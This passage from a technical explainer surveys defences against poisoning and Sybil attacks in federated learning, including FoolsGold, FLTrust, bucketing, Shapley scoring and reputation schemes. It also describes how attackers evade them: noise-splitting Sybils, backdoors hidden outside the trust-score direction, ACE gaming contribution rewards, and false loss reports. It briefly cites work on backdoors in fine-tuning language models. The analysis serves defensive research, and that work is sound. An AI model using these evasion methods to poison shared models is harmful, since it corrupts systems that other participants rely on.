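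A small example shows why some error is unavoidable. Each of ten workers has a loss equal to half the squared distance between a parameter and that worker's best value, which is 0 for nine workers and 10 for the tenth. The best overall value is 1 if the tenth worker is honest and 0 if it is malicious. The aggregator receives the same updates either way, so it will be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. An error of 0.5 gives a squared gradient of 0.25, which is of the same order as $\delta\zeta^2 = 0.9$, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta^2 = 9$.

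Doubling either the malicious share or $\zeta^2$ doubles the bound, and longer training does not lower it. With IID data, however, more data per worker does reduce the damage. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed the median and the trimmed mean in this setting and found that the attackers' contribution to the error is roughly proportional to $\delta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples per worker.

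The bound describes the worst case, so a particular dataset may be easier. It also does not apply when one model can suit every honest worker perfectly, which is possible if the model has enough parameters to fit all their data. In that case honest workers agree more and more as training progresses. Karimireddy and colleagues express this as

$$\mathbb{E}_{j}\,\lVert \nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le B^2\, \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

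where $f_j$ is honest worker $j$'s own error, and show that training can then reach the optimum. They believe that most realistic models are large enough. But their proof also requires $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. Even with $c = 1$, a malicious share of 20% would require the typical disagreement to stay below 29% of the length of the average gradient, which is a lot to ask of ten hospitals with different patients.

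The bound does not cover backdoors either, because it concerns only the average error on honest data. It also does not apply to an aggregator that has its own trustworthy information, such as the small clean dataset that the defence FLTrust relies on.

### Mixing updates before comparing them

*Bucketing*, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, makes the updates more alike before the aggregator compares them. The aggregator shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of size $s$, averages each bucket and applies the median, Krum or another rule to the averages. The variance between honest buckets falls by a factor of $s$. But one malicious update can corrupt the average of its whole bucket, so the malicious share can rise by the same factor. With 25 workers, 5 attackers and $s = 2$, up to 5 of the 13 buckets contain a malicious update.

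The accuracies below, in per cent, are for non-IID data without and with bucketing in pairs:

| Rule | No attackers | Mimic attack, 5 of 25 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 → 98.7 | 92.7 → 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 → 93.3 | 37.3 → 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 → 95.6 | 64.3 → 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 → 97.3 | 78.9 → 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 → 98.8 | 91.5 → 92.6 |

Krum improves considerably against the mimic attack but still performs poorly. The guarantee for Krum with bucketing holds only if fewer than a quarter of the buckets are bad, and 5 of 13 is above that limit.

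*Centred clipping* needs almost no help. It starts from a guess $v$ at the average and limits how far any one update can pull the result away from it:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert}\right).$$

The clipping rule leaves every worker some influence, so it does not erase rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. However, someone has to choose the clipping radius $\tau$, and the right value depends on how much honest updates differ. They call how to choose it automatically an important open question.

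Random shuffling can also produce bad buckets. Allouah and colleagues therefore replace it with *nearest-neighbour mixing*. Before applying a rule, the aggregator replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. In the five-worker example, $n - f = 4$. The four nearest values to any honest update are the four honest ones, so A, B, C and D all become 0.975. E becomes the average of −10, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, which is −1.85. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return 0.975, the honest average.

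Allouah and colleagues measure a rule by a coefficient $\kappa$. The squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average may be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. For Krum and the median, their value for $\kappa$ stays near a constant even when $f = 0$, which fits the failures without attackers. Mixing changes the guarantee to

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1),$$

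which goes to zero with $f$. For larger numbers of attackers the formula promises less than it seems to. Since $(\kappa+1)$ is larger than $\kappa$, the new bound can be smaller than the old one only if $8f < n-f$, that is, if fewer than one worker in nine is malicious.

Their experiments show an improvement well beyond that range. They trained on handwritten digits with 17 workers, 4 of them malicious, and very skewed data (an alpha of 0.1), and tested five attacks: LIE, sign flipping, label flipping, mimic and one that pushes against the honest average. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table gives each defence's lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

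| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Every rule has its highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, but mixing does not give the best result against every attack. Under LIE, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because each is the highest accuracy at any point in the run. Even by this measure, the best defence loses 19 points in its worst case.

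The cancer hospital's update still has no effect on the result under either method. With buckets of two, one bucket averages to zero and the other four to (+0.4, −0.4), so the median is still (+0.4, −0.4). With nearest-neighbour mixing and $f = 1$, each of the nine similar hospitals averages only with the other eight, so the median is again the same. Both methods work well when many honest workers differ in many directions, but they cannot distinguish one unusual honest worker from one attacker.

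### FoolsGold and the opposite premise

All the rules above side with a Sybil attacker who holds a majority of the identities. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, start from a different observation. Honest workers have different data, but Sybils share a goal, so Sybils' updates should be more alike. Their defence, FoolsGold, lowers the weight of workers whose updates are too similar. It does not need to know how many attackers there are, and it sets the weights in four steps:

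1. The aggregator adds up each worker's updates over all rounds so far and computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every two workers' sums. Adding up many rounds removes much of the random variation that could hide a shared goal.
2. It finds each worker's highest similarity, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$. Wherever $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning, and it protects an honest worker who happens to resemble a Sybil.
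3. Each worker gets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, using the reduced similarities. The aggregator then divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one.
4. It replaces each $\alpha_i$ by $\kappa\,(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5)$ and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This $\kappa$ is a setting, unrelated to the coefficient above. With $\kappa = 1$, anything below about 0.38 becomes 0 and anything above about 0.62 becomes 1.

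Suppose A and B are honest and S and T are Sybils:

| | A | B | S | T | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| S | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | 0.95 | 0 |
| T | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | – | 0 |

A's highest similarity is 0.30, with S. S's similarity with T is much higher, at 0.95, so pardoning reduces A's 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.30/0.95, or about 0.09. A's highest similarity is now 0.10, with B, which gives A an $\alpha$ of 0.90. B gets 0.93, and S and T get 0.05 each. The last two steps raise the values for A and B to 1 and lower those for S and T to 0.

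Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on digits with ten honest workers, each holding all the examples of one digit. Without a defence, two Sybils who labelled 1s as 7s made the model classify 96.2% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the attack even when 990 Sybils joined. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils exceeded a third of the workers, even with the exact number of attackers as an input. It removed honest workers because their updates varied much more than the Sybils' did. However, a split with one digit per worker is close to ideal for FoolsGold, because no two honest workers hold examples of the same digit.

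### Where FoolsGold fails

Honest workers with similar data can look like Sybils. Suppose two hospitals in the same city have a similarity of 0.8 with each other and 0.1 with a third hospital elsewhere. The first two get an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and the third gets 0.99. Their final weights are 0, 0 and 1, so FoolsGold discards two honest hospitals although nobody is attacking. If all three were equally alike, dividing by the largest $\alpha$ would restore everyone's weight. The danger is therefore greatest when only some of the honest workers resemble one another.

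Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with honest workers whose data overlapped, up to fully IID data, and the five Sybils succeeded on fewer than 1% of their targets in every combination. FoolsGold therefore stopped the Sybils, but the attack rate does not measure how much weight honest workers lost. In another test, on network traffic, FoolsGold penalised an honest worker for supposedly colluding with the attacker.

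Colluders can also make their updates differ. If two Sybils both want to send $a$, one can send $a + \zeta$ and the other $a - \zeta$, where $\zeta$ now stands for a random vector. With $a = (1, 0)$ and $\zeta = (0, 3)$, the updates are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, yet they add up to $2a$. The trick works best in parameters that affect neither the model nor the attack, such as those for the black borders of digit images. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters and failed when it compared only the most important tenth or fewer. But comparing only about 1% also reduced accuracy, because honest workers began to look alike.

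A more patient attacker can compute the similarities among its own Sybils' updates and send poisoned ones only when the similarities are low. Fung and colleagues estimate that an attacker who keeps similarity below 0.01 needs at least ten Sybils for every honest worker with opposing data. They concede that enough Sybils can defeat the defence. Needing ten Sybils per honest worker is a weak deterrent if identities cost nothing.

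*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares defences directly, with ten honest hospitals and up to 15 Sybils. It measures AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Against identical Sybils, FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888 even when they made up 60% of participants, and it was the only defence based on the updates that worked at every proportion of Sybils. FoolsGold failed once each Sybil added independent noise, because the hospitals' updates shared a clinical signal and were now more alike than the Sybils'. Krum reached an AUC of 0.897 against a minority of noisy Sybils, because the Sybils' updates lay far from one another and from the hospitals' updates.

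FoolsGold does little against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum with $f = 1$, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time. FoolsGold is also hard to scale. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of workers, and the aggregator has to store a history for each worker. A thousand workers require 499,500 comparisons and a thousand stored vectors, each as long as the part of the model being compared.

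### Newer ways to find coalitions

Later methods look for structure in a group of updates, or combine similarity with other evidence. *FedGraph* (2026) addresses backdoors in the fine-tuning of large language models. It connects workers in a graph if their updates are similar enough, then looks for suspicious patterns of connections. As the similarity threshold rises, malicious workers who train towards the same backdoor stay connected while honest workers lose connections, so a stricter threshold separated the groups better. In tests that removed graph features one at a time, the complete method gave the best detection in three of five attack settings and the second-best in the other two. Sybils who add independent noise would undermine the assumption that malicious updates resemble each other, as they did with FoolsGold.

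Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FedLAD*, treat each update as a vector and keep only a linearly independent set, in which no update is a weighted sum of the others. They tested the method against label flipping with ten workers, 20% to 80% of them malicious, on two image datasets and one of news articles, all non-IID. They compared it with five other defences, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, and report low attack success across the whole range of malicious shares. In the abstract they claim high accuracy only up to a malicious share of 50%, but in the introduction they claim it above 50% as well.

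A more basic problem is that a tiny change can make linearly dependent updates independent. For example, (2, 4, 6) is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), but (2, 4, 6.001) is not. In a model with thousands of parameters, ten separately trained updates will almost certainly be linearly independent, whether or not some are malicious. As described, the method should therefore remove little besides exact copies.

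*Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025) studies networks without a server, where each worker combines its neighbours' models with its own. A worker flags a possible coalition only when its neighbours' updates vary very little, it trusts most of those neighbours, and its error on its own data is still high. It then relies mainly on its own model for a fixed number of rounds and resumes combining the neighbours' models with its own if its error falls.

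The check on local error helps with FoolsGold's main weakness, because honest neighbours who agree should normally improve the model. But a well-made backdoor would pass the check, and a worker with unusual data might see high error even from honest neighbours. Bouhaddi and Adi simulated 50 workers for 200 rounds on non-IID digits. Each worker had about four neighbours on average, which is very few for judging whether agreement is suspicious.

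*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) combines 28 measurements of each update with a check for coalitions that drift over time. When a round looks suspicious, the aggregator switches from plain averaging to a more robust rule and keeps that round out of its history. In this threat model, the attacker may know how the method works but cannot see the current honest updates or the thresholds, which excludes the strongest informed attacks. *Power to the Clients* (2025) describes colluders whose updates are each close to the honest ones and do harm only when combined, which would make them harder to detect with any measure of similarity.

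*ProDiGy* (2025) observes that defences against Byzantine workers treat similarity as a sign of honesty, while defences against Sybils treat it as a sign of collusion. Suppose four of five workers send updates of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Krum picks one of the four. FoolsGold gives all four a weight of zero and the fifth a weight of one. Krum's choice is right if the four are honest hospitals with similar patients, and FoolsGold's is right if one person controls all four accounts, but the updates could be identical in both cases.

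## Scoring updates on validation data

An aggregator that has some trustworthy data of its own can do more than compare updates. It can apply each one to the model and measure whether the model improves. Let $L(w)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ on *validation data*, examples that no worker trained on. The score of worker $i$'s update is the loss before the update minus the loss after it:

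$$s_i = L(w_t) - L(w_t + \eta\,\Delta_i),$$

where the step size $\eta$ sets how much of the update the aggregator applies in the trial. A positive score means that the update helped. Gauntlet, a system that pays participants in open training of language models, uses a score of this kind, and in some systems validators test updates on their own private data before they vote.

### Data, step size and threshold

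The ten hospitals show how much depends on the choice of validation data. The model starts by giving each disease a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) on any mix of cases. With $\eta = 1$, the two kinds of update get these scores:

| Tuberculosis cases in the validation data | Update from each of the nine similar hospitals | Update from the cancer hospital |
|---|---|---|
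| 82%, as in all ten hospitals together | +0.18 | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 10%, as in the cancer hospital | −0.40 | +0.24 |

The cancer hospital's honest update gets a clearly negative score on data that represents the whole population. On balanced data, all ten updates get clearly negative scores, because the two biases already fit that mix and any change makes the fit worse.

The step size can change the sign of a score. On the 82% data, the update from the nine hospitals scores +0.18 at $\eta = 1$ but −0.05 at $\eta = 5$, because the larger step overshoots. For small steps the loss is nearly a straight line, and

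$$s_i \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(w_t)\cdot\Delta_i .$$

The score is then positive whenever the update is less than 90 degrees from the step the aggregator would take on its own data.

A threshold of zero would reject every hospital on the balanced data. Keeping a fixed number of the best updates avoids that, but it discards honest updates in rounds without an attacker. Fang and colleagues, who designed the attack tailored to a known aggregation rule, also proposed a defence of this type. *FedChallenger* (Moyeen, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes it as removing updates that worsen the model's loss and accuracy. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same kind of data differently, says the defence is ineffective in many cases.

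### FLTrust

In FLTrust, the aggregator collects a small clean *root dataset*, for instance by paying people to label 100 images. In every round it trains the current model on this dataset, just as a worker would, and obtains a reference update $\Delta_0$. Each worker's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, cut off at zero:

$$T_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$

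The aggregator then rescales every update to the length of the reference and takes an average weighted by the trust scores:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i .$$

Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and three workers send updates with cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4:

| Worker | Update | Length | Cosine | Weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
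| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.15, −0.48) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.33 | (0.3, −0.95) |
| C | (−40, 91.7) | 100 | −0.4 | 0 | (−0.4, 0.92) |

The positive cosines add up to 0.9, so A's weight is 0.6/0.9 and B's is 0.3/0.9. The result is (0.50, 0.22). C's update has no effect, although it is 20 times as long as A's.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, removing one part at a time. Without the cut-off at zero, error rose from 5% to 28% even with no attacker. The weights in the example would become 1.2, 0.6 and −0.8 without the cut-off, and they grow without limit as the sum of the cosines approaches zero. Without rescaling, an attack with very long updates raised error to 94%. Including the reference in the average with a trust score of 1 also led to 94% error under an attack designed against FLTrust. Training on the root dataset alone gave 21% error, so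 the workers' data still helps.

Because the reference doesn't come from the workers, FLTrust can favour a minority of them. Suppose 82% of the root dataset is tuberculosis, the same share as across all ten hospitals, and the model's probability for tuberculosis has risen to 0.85. The nine similar hospitals still send (+0.05, −0.05), since 90% of their cases are tuberculosis. The cancer hospital sends (−0.75, +0.75), and the reference is (−0.03, +0.03). Only the cancer hospital's update has a positive cosine with the reference, so it gets all the weight, and rescaling shortens it to (−0.03, +0.03). This is the right correction, whereas the median would push the probability towards 0.9.

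### Results for FLTrust

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, mostly with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, and a root dataset of 100 examples. Their adaptive attack searches for the updates that do the most harm after FLTrust has weighted and rescaled them. The attacker knows all the honest updates and the server's reference update. The table gives error rates in per cent for skewed data. The trim attack, by Fang and colleagues, is tailored to the trimmed mean and the median.

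| Attack | Digits: plain average | Digits: median | Digits: FLTrust | CIFAR-10: plain average | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 25 | 18 |
| Label flipping | 6 | 6 | 5 | 21 | 45 | 18 |
| Trim attack | 28 | 43 | 6 | 81 | 75 | 20 |
| Adaptive attack | 13 | 90 | 6 | 90 | 82 | 20 |

On IID digits, FLTrust's error was 4% or less under every attack. Under the adaptive attack, its error stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack until between 40% and just over 60% of workers were malicious, depending on the dataset. The limit of one half that applies to the median and Krum does not apply to FLTrust, because the root dataset gives the aggregator evidence that doesn't depend on how many workers are malicious.

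The skew in these tests was mild. Half of the examples of each class went to one group of workers, and the rest were split evenly among the other groups. With ten classes, two examples from the same worker share a label about 28% of the time, compared with 70% for an alpha of 0.5 under the definition of Hsu and colleagues.

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the final error for any number of malicious workers, but the bound is weak. It assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, unlike the loss of a neural network. It also assumes that the workers' data and the root dataset come from the same distribution. Even when the reference is perfect, one step of the proof allows the combined gradient to differ from the true gradient by twice the true gradient's length, which is the difference produced by reversing the true gradient.

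### What clean data can miss

FLTrust depends on a root dataset that resembles the workers' data. To test this, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class. These are the error rates in per cent, again for skewed workers:

| Share of root examples from one class | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 80 |
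| Digits, adaptive attack | 6 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18 | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 20 | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 | 90 |

FLTrust worked under moderate bias, but at 80% bias it failed on CIFAR-10 even without an attacker. In all but the last column, the other nine classes shared the remaining examples evenly, so the root dataset still contained a few of each. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about a root dataset that lacks just one rare group. If the aggregator collected its root data at one of the nine similar hospitals, the reference would match those hospitals' updates. The cancer hospital's update would have a cosine of −1 and a weight of zero, as long as the model's probability for tuberculosis is below 0.9.

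The aggregator can fix a biased sample by labelling more data only if it knows what the sample lacks, but in federated learning the workers' data is private. According to Moyeen and colleagues, FLAD also depends on representative data. This defence trains a neural network on the server's clean data to extract features from updates.

A backdoor is harder to detect with validation data, because clean examples don't contain the trigger. Cao and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on a system that used plain averaging, with digit images split unevenly among clients. The poisoned model got 2% of clean digits wrong, compared with 4% for the model trained without an attack, and the backdoor worked every time. Anyone choosing between the two models by their loss or accuracy on clean digits would probably have picked the poisoned one. Cao and colleagues suspect that the attacker's extra training images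 improved accuracy on clean digits by making the training data more varied.

FLTrust kept the backdoor's success rate at or below 3% on all six datasets. But an update that has a cosine of 0.6 with the reference also has a component at right angles to it that is 0.8 times as long as the update, and the trust score does not depend on what that component does. An attacker could try to put the backdoor in that component. Cao and colleagues' adaptive attack aims only to ruin accuracy, and they did not test a backdoor trained to keep its cosine high.

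Even with representative data and no backdoor, the score of a single update is noisy. Suppose an honest update corrects the model's answer on 6% of all possible examples and spoils it on 4%, raising true accuracy by two percentage points. On 100 validation examples, the expected gain is two correct answers with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the update would look harmful about one time in five. On 10,000 examples, the expected gain is 200 with a standard deviation of about 32, so the update would almost never look harmful. Loss usually varies less than accuracy because it also reflects small changes in the model's probabilities, but it depends on the sample too. If the same small sample is reused in every round, its peculiarities give the same workers an advantage each time.

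### Contribution scores and Shapley values

Some systems pay workers by how much they improve the model, which requires a score for each worker's contribution. The simplest score is *leave-one-out*. The aggregator combines all the updates, combines them again without worker $i$'s, and credits the worker with the difference in loss.

Suppose A and B hold the same data and C holds different data. A model trained with A, B or both gains 10 points of accuracy, and adding C always brings another 6. Leave-one-out scoring gives C 6 points but gives A and B nothing, because removing only one of them doesn't lower accuracy. Adding workers one at a time doesn't solve this, because whichever of A and B comes first gets all 10 points. *ACE* (Xu, Jia et al., 2024) notes that such scores may be inconsistent when the order changes. For the hospitals' updates on balanced validation data, the order even decides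 the sign of the score. Whichever kind of update the aggregator adds first scores −0.08, and the other kind scores +0.08 because it undoes the first.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages a worker's contribution over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ workers, and $v(S)$ is the value of the model that combines only the updates of the workers in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the workers in $S$ come before worker $i$ in a random order. A and B now get 5 points each and C gets 6, which adds up to the full gain of 16.

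The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of workers. Ten workers have 1,024 combinations, twenty have more than a million, and fifty have about $10^{15}$. The aggregator can build each combination from updates it already has, without further training, but it must evaluate every one on the validation data. Xu and colleagues used ten workers in most of their experiments for this reason. Several groups have proposed approximations that require less computation.

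Shapley values do not stop Sybil attacks either. If A registers a second time with the same data, three identities split the 10 points equally, so A gets 6.7 points instead of 5 and B drops from 5 to 3.3.

### ACE: a high score without good data

Xu and colleagues designed ACE for a worker with poor data who wants a larger share of the rewards. The worker does no harm to the model. Instead of training, it predicts the next combined update from the shared models it has already received, and submits that prediction as its own:

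$$\hat{\Delta}_t = \Delta_{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

Here $\Delta_{t-1}$ is the previous combined update, and the matrix $H_t$ describes how the combined update changes as the model moves. Computing $H_t$ exactly would take a lot of computation, so the attacker estimates its effect from the last three rounds with L-BFGS, a standard method. Suppose the model has one parameter, which fell from 10 to 8 and then to 6.4, so the updates were −2 and −1.6. The fall of 2 made the next update 0.4 smaller in size, so the fall of 1.6 should make the next one 0.32 smaller. The attacker therefore submits −1.28.

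The attacker's predictions can be wrong, and the errors build up, so it discards a prediction when the correction term $H_t(w_t - w_{t-1})$ is longer than the model's last move. It then either trains normally or resends the previous combined update with a little noise. If the aggregator scores updates on validation data, the attacker predicts two steps ahead to get a better model. If the aggregator scores updates by their cosine with the combined update, the attacker can also lengthen its own update to pull the combined update closer to its direction.

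In the experiments, the attacker was the lowest-scoring of ten workers. The table shows the attacker's share of the total contribution score on CIFAR-10 when it is honest and when it uses ACE, with its rank under ACE in brackets. CFFL scores a worker by the accuracy of its own model on validation data. RFFL scores a worker by the cosine similarity between its update and the combined update.

| Workers' data | CFFL | RFFL |
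|---|---|---|
| IID | 9.9% → 10.5% (1st) | 9.6% → 19.2% (1st) |
| Different amounts | 8.6% → 10.6% (2nd) | 4.5% → 19.6% (1st) |
| Different numbers of classes | 7.9% → 11.5% (2nd) | 9.6% → 18.9% (1st) |

If rewards followed the RFFL scores, the attacker's payment would more than quadruple in the middle row. ACE took 0.004 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, while honest training took 1.10 seconds. With fifty workers, the attacker rose from last place to first under both scores in all three data settings.

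ACE can defeat an accuracy score because the submitted model is accurate. It contains what the other workers learned, and validation data cannot show whose data produced an improvement. The shared model's accuracy sometimes rose, since ACE's prediction replaced an update trained on poor data. Xu and colleagues say that accuracy stayed within 1% of the best result, but they also report a drop from 71.8% to 70.4% with IID data and CFFL on CIFAR-10.

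They then tried five ways to detect the attacker: Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold, FABA (which flags the update furthest from the average) and Sniper (which keeps the largest group of updates that are all close to one another). Although the aggregator knew how many malicious updates to expect, precision never exceeded 0.022, while picking a worker at random gave 0.100. In most settings it was 0.017 or zero. With one accusation in each of 60 rounds, 0.017 means the defence picked the right worker once.

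Guessing did better because these defences mostly flag updates far from the rest, and a prediction of the combined update lies near the centre. Flagging the most central update instead would risk catching the most typical honest worker. FoolsGold does little against any lone attacker. Xu and colleagues expect FLTrust to fail too, but they did not test it. Commit and reveal would not help either, because ACE uses only shared models from past rounds and doesn't copy anyone's current update.

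### Scores need updates that privacy hides

Every score so far requires the aggregator to see individual updates, but an update can reveal the data it was trained on. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) cites research that reconstructed training data from shared gradients alone. *Secure aggregation* prevents this by having workers add random masks that cancel out in the sum.

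Suppose three workers have updates of 2, 5 and −1. A and B agree on a mask of 7, which A adds and B subtracts. C and A do the same with 3, and B and C with 4. The aggregator receives:

| Worker | Update | Masks | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7 − 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | −7 + 4 | 2 |
| C | −1 | +3 − 4 | −2 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The sum is correct, but each separate value looks random, so the aggregator cannot use them to compute a loss score, a cosine similarity or a median. It also cannot tell a hugely inflated update from any other.

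Assumpcao and Villas therefore score only the combined model. At the start of each round, a group of workers measure the current model's loss on their own data and report it. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the aggregator restores the approved model and lowers the reputation of everyone who trained in the round. Otherwise it approves the current model, and the workers who reported the highest losses train next.

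They tested this with twelve workers on a small synthetic dataset, with one worker sending either random noise or reversed updates. Accuracy came close to the 80% reached without an attacker, about the same as with the trimmed mean. The median reached about 60%, and plain averaging failed. They leave backdoor attacks for future work.

The threshold also allows slow damage. Each approved model becomes the standard for the next, so the loss can rise by 20% four times in a row and more than double without triggering a recovery. Workers can also report false losses, because nobody can check them. In the experiments, nine workers reported in each round. If the last approved average was 1.0 and eight workers report 1.0 again, the ninth can force a recovery by claiming any loss above 3.25. Claiming a high loss also helps a malicious worker get chosen for training.

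### Checking encrypted updates

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, so updates can be inspected without being revealed. ShieldFL uses this method with two servers that each hold half of the decryption key. Together they check that each encrypted update has length 1 and measure its cosine similarity with a reference. If the servers follow the procedure, the length check stops inflated updates, and the cosine similarity measures how closely an update's direction matches the reference. Neither check can show that a worker's labels were correct or that its update contains no backdoor.

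ShieldFL treats the update least similar to the previous combined update as poisoned, and weights every update by 1 minus its cosine similarity to this reference. The reference has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so its weight is zero. Even in a round without attackers, ShieldFL therefore excludes the honest worker whose update is least similar to the previous combined update.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found that ShieldFL also fails to keep updates private. Before the second server decrypts a worker's update $x$ and the reference $y$, the first server hides both with the same random noise $r$. The second server sees $x + r$ and $y + r$, and subtraction removes the noise:

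$$(x + r) - (y + r) = x - y .$$

If the worker's value is $x = 5$, the reference is $y = 3$ and $r = 40$ is added to both, the second server receives 45 and 43, which reveal that the worker's value is 2 above the reference. In the first stage of the check, $y$ is the previous combined update, which every worker receives. If one worker passes it to the second server, that server can recover every worker's update. Earlier analyses had found privacy leaks in two similar schemes, PEFL and LSFL.

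According to Wu and colleagues, using different noise for the two vectors would make the cosine wrong. This seems too pessimistic. With separate noise $r$ and $s$, the product for each parameter is

$$(x + r)(y + s) = xy + sx + ry + rs .$$

The first server knows $r$ and $s$ and holds $x$ and $y$ in encrypted form, so it should be able to subtract the last three terms while they are still encrypted.

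Wu and colleagues instead use a form of encryption that lets a server multiply two encrypted numbers directly. The first server computes the products, masks them with fresh noise and sends them to the second, which decrypts and adds them up. The first server then subtracts the total noise. The protocol reveals only the final cosine to the first server and only masked numbers to the second. It takes two exchanges between the servers instead of four.

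The new scheme still requires that the two servers do not collude. If one of them is malicious, the updates stay private, but that server can tamper with the calculation and make the results wrong. As a future remedy, Wu and colleagues suggest *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. These could show that a server calculated a cosine correctly or that an update is below a length limit. However, a worker who trained on flipped labels could also keep its update below the limit and prove it.

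## Reputation built up over many rounds

One rejected update is weak evidence that the worker who sent it is malicious. The check from the first section rejects 90% of malicious updates and 10% of honest ones, so when 1% of workers are malicious, only 8% of those who fail a single round are malicious. Each further failure multiplies the odds that a worker is malicious by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the malicious share is 45% among workers who fail two rounds out of two and 88% among those who fail three out of three.

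*Reputation* is a score that adds up this kind of evidence. The calculation assumes that attackers attack in every round and that the check rejects honest workers at random. In practice, an attacker can behave honestly in most rounds, and the cancer hospital from the earlier examples sends an unusual update in every round.

An aggregator can also keep the past updates themselves, as FoolsGold does. Fung and colleagues tested it with and without this history against five Sybils that trained on one example at a time, which makes updates vary a lot between rounds. With the history, FoolsGold stopped attacks that succeeded without it. attestedFL, by Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), records each worker's training and checks the record for signs of malicious behaviour.

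### Three ways to keep score

A *sliding window* covers only the last $W$ rounds. The aggregator counts how many of a worker's updates failed in those rounds and excludes the worker if the count exceeds a limit. With a window of ten rounds and a limit of three failures, the aggregator excludes a worker after a fourth failure within the window. A failure from eleven rounds ago no longer counts.

An *exponential moving average* lets old rounds fade gradually. One possible rule is

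$$R \leftarrow 0.9R + 0.1s,$$

where $s$ is +1 for an accepted update and −1 for a rejected one. Suppose newcomers start at 0.5 and the aggregator excludes anyone below 0.1. Three straight rejections take a newcomer to 0.35, 0.215 and 0.094, so the aggregator excludes it after the third. A worker with a perfect score of 1 lasts for six. Any one round loses half its weight after about seven more.

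A moving average of 0.5 can belong to a newcomer or to a worker with hundreds of mixed rounds behind it. *Beta reputation* separates the two cases. It treats the worker's chance of passing the check as an unknown probability and describes it with a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. If every value is equally likely at the start, then after $a$ accepted and $r$ rejected updates the expected value is

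$$\frac{a+1}{a+r+2}.$$

*Subjective logic* expresses the same evidence as belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to one:

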